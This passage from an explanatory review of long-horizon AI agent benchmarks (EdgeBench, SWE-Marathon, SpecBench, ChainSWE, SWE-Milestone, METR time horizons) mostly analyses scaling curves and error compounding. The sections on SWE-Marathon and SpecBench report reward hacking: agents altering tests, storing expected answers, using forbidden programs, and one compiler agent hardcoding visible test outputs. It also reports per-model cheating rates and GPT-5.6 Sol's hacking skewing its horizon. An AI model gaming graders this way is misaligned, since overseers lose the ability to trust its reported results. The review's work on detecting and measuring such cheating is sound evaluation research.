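The paper reports an R² of 0.998, so the curve accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the average score over time. It also reports close fits for 80 tasks over 28 hours and 18 tasks over 72 hours.

Such a high figure is not very surprising, because a best score can never fall and averaging over many tasks smooths out the jumps. Almost any flexible curve that rises and levels off should therefore fit well. Zhu and colleagues tried three other curves of this kind, which had typical errors between 0.398 and 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the curve they chose.

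They also fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest with a typical error below one point. This is a stricter test, but not a very hard one. Opus 4.8's score rose by only 3.2 points between hours 6 and 12, so even a forecast of no further progress would have been off by only a few points.

Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation for the shape. If x is the share of the reachable score that an agent already has, they assume that

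dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

Progress depends on x because finished parts help with the others, and on 1 − x because less and less remains to do. Time enters as a logarithm because, in Zhu and colleagues' model, each further level of difficulty multiplies the amount of searching. Solving the equation gives the curve above. The explanation is plausible, but the other curves don't rely on it and fit nearly as well, so the close fit is weak evidence that agents make progress this way. Zhu and colleagues also expect the curve to fail where tasks contain strong bottlenecks.

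### What repeated feedback adds

An agent's best score also rises if it keeps trying and sometimes gets lucky. To measure how much of the improvement comes from more than luck, Zhu and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 12 hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways. In one, it worked continuously and kept its files and the judge's comments. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, starting from nothing each time, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, and the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1.

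The 6.9-point difference shows that agents benefit from keeping their earlier work and what they learned from it. It doesn't show how much the judge helps, because the separate attempts also received comments. To measure that, researchers would have to compare 12-hour runs with and without the judge.

On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored higher with a context window of one million tokens than with one of 200,000. The gap was 5.8 points after 2 hours and 4.4 points after 12, even though the agent could save notes and files in both cases.

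For these reasons, the curve measures more than the effect of thinking. During 12 hours, an agent thinks, runs programs, waits for the servers and learns more about the judge's criteria. In the gravitational-wave task, the judge's feedback showed the agent which part of its analysis was weakest, which a model would not have known if it had thought for just as long without submitting anything.

The curve is still better evidence of how time affects scores than a comparison of short and long runs. Each point covers the same agent on the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty or agent ability can't explain the rise. The agent also can't affect the result by deciding when to stop. But as on Terminal-Bench, the score 2 hours into a 12-hour run may differ from the score under a 2-hour limit.

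### Do agents learn twice as fast every three months?

Zhu and colleagues also compare models released since September 2025. They chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, 6.9 points on average, and measured how much each model gained in two hours. They call this gain "learning speed", although it comes from the model's files, notes and context, and the model itself doesn't change during a run.

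GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex had seven months earlier. A line through the leading models shows gains doubling roughly every three months. Newer models didn't consistently submit more often, but a larger share of their submissions improved the score, so more attempts alone don't explain the trend.

Even when first attempts are similar, a newer model may know better methods that it only uses on its second or third attempt. The two-hour gain would then come partly from training rather than from what the model learned during the run. The choice of tasks also affects the result, because it excludes those on which newer models did much better from the start. The trend covers less than a year, so it is a poor basis for predicting the next few years.

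### Attempts to fool SWE-Marathon's graders

Reward hacking means satisfying the grader without doing the intended work. An agent might change the tests, store the expected answers or hand the work to a forbidden program. In 13.8% of SWE-Marathon's runs, the agent attempted this at least once. In 10.2%, or 132 runs, the final submission contained a clear attempt to get around the grader.

To find these cases, Desai and colleagues had a language model examine the trajectory, submitted files and grader's output for all 1,300 runs. It gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1, based on what the agent did, not how it described its actions. A score of at least 0.3 counted as an attempt, and a score of at least 0.85 meant the submission itself contained the workaround.

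None of the 132 submissions counted as a pass. Some graders check whether the agent has altered protected files or monitor which other programs its solution starts. Others use tests the agent never saw. Before release, the team also ran cheating trials like Terminal-Bench's and fixed 12 weaknesses. In the later talk, covering 1,400 runs, Desai gives slightly lower rates of 12.8% and 9%, again with no rewarded cases.

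The audit recognized no rewarded cases, but a trick that fooled the grader and left no trace in the trajectory would look like a legitimate pass. Desai and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds.

The rates differ greatly between models. Submissions contained a workaround in 26.0% of GPT-5.5's runs and 22.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but in 1.0% of Opus 4.8's and 0.5% of Opus 4.7's. Long tasks evidently don't lead every model to cheat. Because SWE-Marathon has no short tasks for comparison, the overall rate doesn't show that long runs increase cheating. In one case, the agent turned to the grader after only about 25 steps, after concluding that the real work wasn't feasible.

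### Tests that the agent can see and tests that it can't

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the problem without reading trajectories. They built 30 programming tasks, from a small program that reads data files (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each task has two sets of tests. The agent can see and run the first, which tests one feature at a time. The held-out set, which the agent never sees, tests those features in combination.

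For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A held-out test combines all three in one query. The written instructions require such combinations, so a complete solution should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible one and call the result the reward hacking gap. One database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points.

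Nearly all agents did very well on the visible tests, but the gap was larger for weaker models and larger tasks. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the gap's 90th percentile, the value that only a tenth of the runs exceed, and found that it rises by about 27 points when the reference solution is ten times as long. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But size predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21), and some large tasks had small gaps.

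The name of the measure is misleading, because most of the gaps didn't come from cheating. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found few deliberate tricks. More often, the agent had built each feature separately and the features didn't work together, as in the database. Larger programs also have more features that can interfere with each other, so the gap should grow somewhat with program size even if agents don't game the tests.

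The one exception was an agent that was supposed to write a compiler and stored the expected results of the visible tests. Its program passed 97% of those tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software that managed the run kept the version with the higher visible score and discarded the real compiler.

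Showing the agents some combined tests didn't reliably narrow the gap. It fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler task, and hardly changed on several others.

### How flaws in a grader can link length to score

If longer runs give an agent more chances to find a flaw, part of any link between length and score may come from exploitation. In this invented example, an agent does the real work successfully in 30% of runs, however much time it has. In the other runs, it has a 5% chance each hour of finding a flaw that the grader doesn't catch:

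| Time limit | Passes through real work | Passes through a flaw | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 30% | 6.8% | 36.8% |
| 10 hours | 30% | 28.1% | 58.1% |
| 20 hours | 30% | 44.9% | 74.9% |

The reported score doubles even though the agent gets no better at the work. A reader who saw only the last column would conclude that more time helps a lot.

Exploitation can also have the opposite effect. In SWE-Marathon, runs with attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as runs without them on the same task. If the graders had missed these attempts, some of the shortest runs would have counted as successes, making short runs look better than they were. The graders caught them, so they count as short failures, and short runs without exploits may have passed more often than the published figures for short runs suggest.

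Researchers can check for this by measuring both visible and held-out scores as a run continues. The agent is using the extra time to improve the software if both scores rise, but is fitting its work to the tests if only the visible score does. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between the two scores didn't disappear as agents took more steps, and often grew in the worst cases.

EdgeBench hides its test cases, but the same judge scores an agent's submissions and produces the scores in the published curve. After 224 submissions, an agent may have learned something about that judge that wouldn't help it elsewhere. Scoring saved copies of the agent's work from different hours on new cases, without ever giving the agent the results, would show how much of the rise in score carries over to those cases.

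## ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone: the same work done piece by piece and in sequence

No agent passed more than 30% of its runs on SWE-Marathon. Long tasks could be hard because there is more to get right, or because an agent's earlier work makes its later work harder. The benchmarks ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone help separate these explanations by giving agents the same pieces of work twice, once separately and once in sequence.

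### Four repairs at 80% each

Suppose a task consists of four repairs, and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time. If the repairs don't affect each other, the agent will complete the task 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. This low score isn't evidence that the agent is especially weak at long work.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around. If every step succeeds with probability p and a single mistake ruins the run, the chance of a perfect run falls to s after

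H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For a 50% chance of a perfect run, an agent with p = 99% can take about 69 steps, and one with p = 99.9% can take about 693. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task ten times as long.

The formula underestimates the chance of success for an agent that runs tests and corrects its mistakes, and overestimates it if one mistake makes the next more likely.

### Chains of related bugs

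*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) takes bugs from SWE-bench-style datasets and arranges them in the order developers fixed them. Bugs belong to the same chain if their fixes change some of the same files, functions or classes. The benchmark has 100 chains with 304 bugs from 54 Python projects, and 97 of the chains have exactly three bugs. To avoid chains that agents fail only because the bugs are too hard, the team kept those in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could solve more than half of the bugs separately.

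In the separate runs, the software applies the developers' own fixes for all earlier bugs before the agent starts on the next one. In the sequential runs, the agent continues in the repository it has already changed, but starts a new conversation for each bug.

Across seven models and three ways of managing context, accuracy per bug fell from 58.9% in the separate runs to 36.5% in the sequential ones. It fell in all 21 combinations. In chains of three, the average success rates at each position were:

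| Repository contains | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' earlier fixes | 55.4% | 62.8% | 64.9% |
| The agent's own earlier changes | 55.8% | 34.9% | 21.9% |

When the earlier fixes were correct, agents solved the later bugs slightly more often than the first, so the later bugs aren't harder in themselves. The first bug is a useful check because both kinds of run start it from the same code, and their results on it are almost the same.

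Where Jin and colleagues could trace a later failure to a particular file, changes the agent had failed to make outnumbered unnecessary ones by about nine to one. In one chain, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to the second bug by adding a script that reproduced it, but did not fix the library. The model could solve the third bug in the separate run, but in the sequential run several tests failed because the second fix was missing.

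This example also suggests that the grader may count one failure twice. The pass-to-pass tests for a later bug come from a point in the project's history when the developers had already fixed the earlier bugs, so some of those tests may pass only if the earlier fix is present. Unless the grader leaves them out, an agent that missed the earlier fix will also fail the later bug, even if it repairs that bug correctly. The score would then make the later repair look harder than it was.

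### How many later failures come from earlier ones?

Jin and colleagues examined 663 failures on second and third bugs in the simplest of the three context settings, which keeps the whole conversation about a bug. In 318 of these failures (48%), the model had solved the same bug when it started from correct code. The success rates by position imply about 900 failures on these later bugs across all seven models, so the 663 are probably only some of them.

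Some of the 318 may also be due to chance, since an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, as the repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified showed. Counting the bugs that the agent solved in sequence but not separately would show how often this happens. Chance can't explain the average fall of 22 points, though, because it would raise scores as often as it lowered them.

The paper's appendix is inconsistent with the average gap of 22 points between the success rates of separate and sequential runs. The appendix breaks down the success rates by source dataset, and the gap is at most 11 points for every dataset, so the two sets of results can't both describe the same runs. The 22-point figure is probably the better one because it agrees with the main results table and the results by position.

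Sequential runs also put an agent at a disadvantage if it fixes a bug correctly but differently from the developers, because its fix may not fit the tests for the next bug, which were written for the developers' version. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent sometimes can't infer what later tests will require from the description of the earlier bug.

### From bug fixes to new features

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) use larger pieces of work in *SWE-Milestone*. They grouped the changes between two releases of a project into milestones, each with one development goal, and worked out which milestones depend on which. The benchmark has 98 milestones from seven projects in five programming languages. In the sequential runs, an agent works in the same repository throughout and receives each milestone once it has completed that milestone's prerequisites.

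Scores were above 80% in the separate runs, but the best score in the sequential runs was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenHands. Scores fell most on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 93.2% to 21.1%.

These figures are not pass rates. The score for a milestone combines two measures:

- Recall is the share of the tests for new behavior that the agent makes pass.
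- Precision is (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1), where "fixed" is the number of those tests that now pass and "broken" is the number of older tests that have stopped passing.

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. For example, an agent that makes 12 of 17 new tests pass and breaks four old ones has a recall of 71%, a precision of 76% and a score of 73%. If it breaks 100 old tests instead, its precision falls to 12% and its score to 20%.

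Breaking 100 tests isn't difficult, because the average milestone has 6,218 older tests and only about 17 new ones. A test that breaks early and stays broken can also lower the score of every later milestone, so the benchmark, like ChainSWE, may count the same damage repeatedly.

Gemini 3 Pro had the best sequential result on the stricter measure, the share of milestones for which every test passes, at 13.37%. Opus 4.6 in OpenHands completed only 8.46% of milestones, despite its higher score.

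Agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate as the projects went on. Opus 4.6 in OpenHands made 55% of the new tests pass, but its precision was 37%. Deng and colleagues conclude that agents can still write new code late in a sequence but fail to keep existing code working. But if each milestone counts earlier breakage again, precision would fall even if the agent had stopped breaking things.

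Working in sequence also changed how many turns agents took. After some initial exploration, they generally took fewer turns per milestone in the first half of a project than in the separate runs, at the lowest about 83% as many. This was probably because they already knew the code. Later they took more turns, which Deng and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors. Part of the link between long runs and failure may therefore come from agents dealing with problems they created earlier.

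More time didn't reliably help them recover. GPT 5.3-Codex worked for an average of 18.75 hours per project in the OpenHands harness, which restarts an agent's session automatically, and scored 26.47%. In the Codex harness, it worked for 8.23 hours and scored 28.88%. The harnesses differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time.

### The horizon residual

Comparing average scores for separate and sequential work doesn't tell us how often an agent should complete the whole task. *Benchmarking the Residual* gives a formula for this. If an agent passes stage i with probability qᵢ when it starts from a prepared state with the earlier stages complete, its expected success rate on the whole task is

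P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The horizon residual compares this with the success rate in full runs:

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

For the four repairs at 80%, P_expected is 0.41. If the agent completes the whole task in only 10% of runs, it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted, and the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10) = 1.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The residual is zero when the prediction is right and negative when the agent does better than predicted, perhaps because it learned something from the first repair that helped with the others.

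If researchers also record success at each stage of the full runs, they can divide the residual among the stages. *Benchmarking the Residual* gives an example in which four repairs contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, corresponding to success rates of 65%, 49%, 44% and 72% instead of 80% each. The third repair has the largest shortfall, but the agent may have made the mistake behind it during the first or second. The shortfall on the first repair can't come from earlier work, but it might come from having to deal with instructions for all four repairs at once.

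A reliable estimate takes many runs. With m attempts at each of the stages and m full runs, the variance of the residual is approximately

(1/m) × [Σ (1 − qᵢ)/qᵢ + (1 − P_observed)/P_observed]

In the example, the bracketed terms add up to 1 + 9 = 10. With 20 attempts of each kind, the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 2.8 nats, so the true shortfall could be from almost nothing to a factor of 16. With 100 attempts of each kind, the interval narrows to 0.8–2.0 nats.

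### Why a residual doesn't identify a cause

Multiplying the stage rates assumes that the agent needs every stage, can't return to a failed one, and would reach each stage in a state like the prepared one. The separate and full runs must also be comparable in other ways. A positive residual can appear without any harm from earlier work:

- Four separate runs may have four times the budget of one full run.
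- The instructions for a single stage may tell the agent where to look, which it would otherwise have to find out.
- The prepared code may contain the developers' version of the earlier stages, which fits the later tests better than another correct version would.

Researchers also have to multiply the success rates within each task before averaging over tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds at the repairs in half of the tasks and succeeds at 60% of them in the other half. Its average rate is 80%, and using that average for every task would give a completion rate of 0.8⁴ = 41% on four-repair tasks. The agent will actually complete (1 + 0.6⁴) / 2 = 56% of them.

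Even in a well-matched comparison, a positive residual could come from damaged code, a cluttered conversation, a forgotten goal or skipped checks. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to change one at a time, for instance by repairing the code halfway through without changing the conversation.

### In ChainSWE, complete chains fail almost as often either way

SWE-Milestone's scores aren't probabilities, so multiplying them would make no sense. ChainSWE's published results allow a rough estimate of the residual. In the separate runs, agents solved every bug in 20.0% of chains on average. Since earlier changes couldn't affect later attempts, this is an estimate of P_expected. In the sequential runs, agents solved every bug in 17.0% of chains, so the residual is ln(20.0 / 17.0) = 0.16 nats. Having several bugs to fix thus explains most of the failures to complete a chain. With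 only 100 chains, the three-point difference is uncertain, though the rate fell in 17 of the 21 combinations.

When agents fix bugs in sequence, accuracy per bug falls far, but success on whole chains hardly changes. An agent completes a chain only if all its earlier fixes passed, so in those chains it always continues from code that works at least well enough for the tests. The fall in accuracy per bug comes mainly from the chains that agents don't complete. In sequence, agents solved the third bug about 22% of the time, mostly in chains where they had also solved the first two. After an early failure, they rarely solved the last bug.

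The harm in ChainSWE therefore seems to come mostly from repairs that failed their tests, rather than from repairs that passed but left hidden problems. Running the tests after each stage would then catch most of the harmful repairs before the agent built on them. But a sequence of three bugs is short, and hidden problems may matter more over dozens of changes.

### Mistakes in the conversation

An agent's earlier mistakes can also affect its later work through the text it has already written. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of many common words, each with a number. On each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

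Most of the seven models in this test were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the runs continued, which a constant error rate can't explain.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones. They varied the share of wrong answers but kept the format and the number of turns the same, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model made a new one. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. This kept old errors from being counted twice, which may happen in ChainSWE.

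Length alone made smaller models less accurate. They did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer was correct. Models with more than 200 billion parameters hardly had this problem, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 no matter how many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the text. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models didn't refer back to their old answers when reasoning about the new one.

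Telling models to check their previous answers worked less well. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks filled up their context and accuracy then dropped sharply. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped, but this works only because the task requires nothing except the latest total, whereas a coding agent may need something it read an hour earlier.

Adding numbers is also far simpler than developing software. For more realistic evidence, Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three other agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures looked similar. They note that these judgments are subjective.

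ChainSWE tests this directly in coding agents with a third kind of run, in which the agent kept both its changed code and its conversation from one bug to the next. Average accuracy was 36.9%, compared with 36.5% when each bug had a new conversation. This fits the result for reasoning models, since ChainSWE ran its reasoning models at medium effort. It also suggests that the damage was in the code, which an agent can't avoid by reasoning afresh. GPT-5.5's accuracy even rose from 42.2% to 46.8% when it kept the conversation. But in the simplest setting, keeping the conversation raised the largest context from about 48,000 tokens to only 64,000, so a much longer history might still do harm.

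Experiments like these are necessary because ordinary results are hard to interpret. *Benchmarking the Residual* points out that in SWE-Marathon, none of the 71 runs in which the harness summarized old context passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. The summaries may have lost important information, or they may have been used mainly in runs that were already going badly.

### Recording what depends on what

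A benchmark can separate the amount of work from the depth of dependency only if it records how the parts of each task are connected. *LOOPSBENCH* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 112 tasks from university courses, open-source projects and published research. The tasks have more than 5,300 parts in total, each with its own tests.

LoopsBench records a dependency when two parts change the same section of a file, or when the later part uses something the earlier one defines. It ignores files that most changes touch, since these would make nearly everything appear connected. It can miss dependencies that run through settings or data formats, so the recorded depth is a minimum.

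One course task, on optimizing database queries, has 26 parts in a single chain, so its depth is 26. Another, on computer networks, has 22 parts but a depth of only 3. If an agent passed each part 95% of the time, the product formula would give success rates of 26% for the first task (0.95²⁶) and 32% for the second (0.95²²). The formula uses only the number of parts, so a much larger gap between the actual success rates would suggest that depth matters, provided that the parts were equally hard.

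Partial scores are harder to compare because LoopsBench counts the tests for a part only after the agent has passed every part it depends on. Failing the first part of the database task blocks credit for the other 25 parts, while a failure on the network task blocks far fewer.

The strongest agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, completed 16.96% of the tasks in a single session. When the software kept sending it back to unfinished work, it completed 25.00%. Continuing evidently helped, but both percentages combine tasks of every size and depth.

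*Benchmarking the Residual* describes a cleaner experiment with four kinds of task. Each task would be either a set of independent repairs or a chain of dependent changes, with either easy or hard parts. Researchers would measure the agent's success on each part separately, then choose parts so that the independent and chained tasks had the same number of parts and similar success rates per part. If only the amount of work mattered, the agent would complete independent and chained tasks about equally often.

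## METR's time horizon: task length in human working time

METR measures a task by how long it takes a person, while LoopsBench describes a task by its parts and the connections between them. From these times, METR calculates an agent's time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes with a given probability. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, not that the agent runs for two hours.

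### Timing people, then running agents

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in early 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization times its tasks by hiring professionals with about five years of experience on average, giving them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asking them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. In the original study, people failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, according to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software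 tasks*.

According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR couldn't get usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those. Measured times are missing most often for long tasks. METR had them for only five of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more.

Each agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. Before publishing a result, METR's staff look for reward hacking and check whether the model had enough tokens.

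### From pass rates to a horizon

METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the agent's predicted chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the agent's 50% horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that best fit the agent's successes and failures, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

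The same formula is easier to read as odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

When t equals h, the odds are even. The horizon for any other success rate q is

t_q = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. Tasks the agent completes four times out of five are therefore about a tenth as long as tasks it completes half the time. The curve also predicts that the agent will fail 6% of tasks that take a person seven minutes.

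Among tasks near a model's 50% horizon, the success rate can vary widely from one task to another. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which is around its horizon. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How long the agents themselves work

METR doesn't publish exact running times because they depend heavily on the harness and on the speed of the AI company's servers. It says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. They write code faster. They also take fewer actions, because they often get the code right on the first try and need to look up less. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) mentions tasks that take experts eight hours and recent models less than two.

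METR limits the tokens and time for its runs. A run that would have succeeded with a larger budget counts as a failure, which makes the agent's measured horizon too short. METR's check on token budgets should catch the worst cases, but you can't tell from a single horizon how much an agent would gain from more tokens.

Some models may make better use of additional output tokens than others. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR suggested this hypothesis in a note published on December 5, 2026. METR was trying to explain why newer models in OpenAI's data had suddenly become much better at predicting text, while two indexes of their measured abilities showed no such jump. If the hypothesis is correct, which of two models has the longer time horizon could depend on the token limit, and METR would have to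 report horizons at several limits to show this.

### From minutes to a work week

The estimates below come from METR. The first four predate METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered the figures for recent models. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR's Ajeya Cotra (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
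| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so a few lucky or unlucky runs could move the estimate by many hours.

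METR published results from a revised suite on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite includes much longer tasks, which removes the old ceiling. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But METR estimated how long people would need for these tasks, so the one-week figure is probably rougher than GPT-4's 3.5 minutes.

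The update also includes work that software can't easily grade, and the models did much worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### A corrected error and other choices that move the number

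Until March 3, 2026, METR fitted its curves with a penalty on large values of the slope, β. Such penalties, called regularization, are meant to keep a model from fitting noise in the data, but this one made all the curves too flat. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong agent's horizon, and the agent succeeds at most of them. A flatter curve through those high success rates falls to 50% at a longer task length, which inflates the horizon. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

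Other choices matter more. The table shows what several of them do to the estimates for Opus 4.6, with some of METR's percentage changes converted to times:

| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same slope β for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
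| All three changes | 5 h 36 min | 1 h 3 min |

There is a good argument for using one slope. When METR left out a family of tasks and predicted the results on it, the version with a shared slope predicted them best. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope predicted better than separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures.

The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from leaving out RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Contamination could produce this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorization. METR's researcher thinks the drop more likely shows that a handful of tasks can change a horizon a great deal.

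The tasks with the longest recorded human times probably include many whose times are too high. METR found that 80% of its estimates for untimed tasks are within a factor of four of the true length. Its correction for these errors is very uncertain, and their real effect could be anything from no change to a 60% reduction in the strongest models' 50% horizons.

Another problem with the human times has the opposite effect. METR leaves out people who failed, so the times are censored in the same way as agents' runs on Terminal-Bench. Suppose two people finish a task in three and five hours, and a third, who would have needed 12, runs out of time after eight. METR's figure would be the geometric mean of the two successful times, √(3 × 5) = 3.9 hours. Including the third person's 12 hours would raise it to 5.6. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that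 taking failed human attempts into account raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The standard figure for Opus 4.6 could therefore be too high or too low.

The growth rate is more stable than the horizons. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which kept METR's tasks, the doubling time changed by less than 10% whichever method was used. The doubling time since 2023 fell more, from 165 days to 131, when METR moved from its earlier suite of 170 tasks to one with 228. The same move raised METR's horizon estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

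For GPT-5.6 Sol, the time horizon depended more on how METR counted runs with reward hacking than on any of these choices. In June 2026, METR estimated the model's horizon at about 11.3 hours if cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Metavert reports that METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

### A constant chance of failure

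Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve than METR's. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a sample:

p = (1/2)^(t / h)

An agent's chance of success halves each time the human working time for a task increases by the agent's 50% horizon, so the horizon is the agent's half-life. This resembles the baseline for ChainSWE, which multiplies the success rates of a task's parts, except that here each part is one minute of human time.

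Under constant hazard, as this assumption is called, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon:

t₈₀ = h × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32h

If hazard is constant, a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the lower figure for Mythos Preview, would imply an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours. The same assumption gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but METR's fitted curve gives only about 1 hour and 10 minutes. Opus 4.6 therefore appears to fail much more often than constant hazard predicts on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon.

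Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, 2026), he discusses an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more general curve:

p = e^(−(λt)^k)

The constant λ sets the overall failure rate, and k sets how that rate changes with task length. When k = 1, the hazard is constant. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, so the failure rate per minute of human time is lower on longer tasks. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, or about 1.8 hours for an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon.

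The data don't show whether an agent becomes more reliable the longer it works on a task, because they record only whether each attempt passed, not when it went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same success curve as an agent that improves as it works. Suppose an agent has a constant half-life of 40 hours on familiar kinds of work and one hour on unfamiliar kinds, and tasks of every length are split evenly between the two. Its overall 50% horizon is 3.9 hours. A single constant hazard for all tasks would then put its 80% horizon at 76 minutes, but the actual figure is 42 minutes, even though the agent's chance of failure never changes during any task.

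METR's data look like such a mixture. Besides the GPT-5 example, Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases. This would happen in about 60% of cases if the attempts were independent and success rates depended only on the agent and the task's human time.

Part of the gap for Opus 4.6 also comes from a few failures on very short tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so even occasional failures make the fitted curve much flatter. When METR changed all results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to over two hours. With a 50% horizon of nine hours, constant hazard would predict an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, so most of the gap disappears.

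The choice of curve matters even more when an agent has to be highly reliable. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit about equally well overall, with METR's slightly ahead, but that their estimates of the task length an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

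### What human time measures, and what it misses

A task's human time is the same for every agent, and it doesn't change when an agent gets stuck or runs out of budget. This avoids the main problem with counting an agent's steps, which on SWE-bench Verified made failed runs look longer overall even though they were shorter than successful ones on the same task. If success falls as human time rises, it can't be because failed attempts made the tasks longer.

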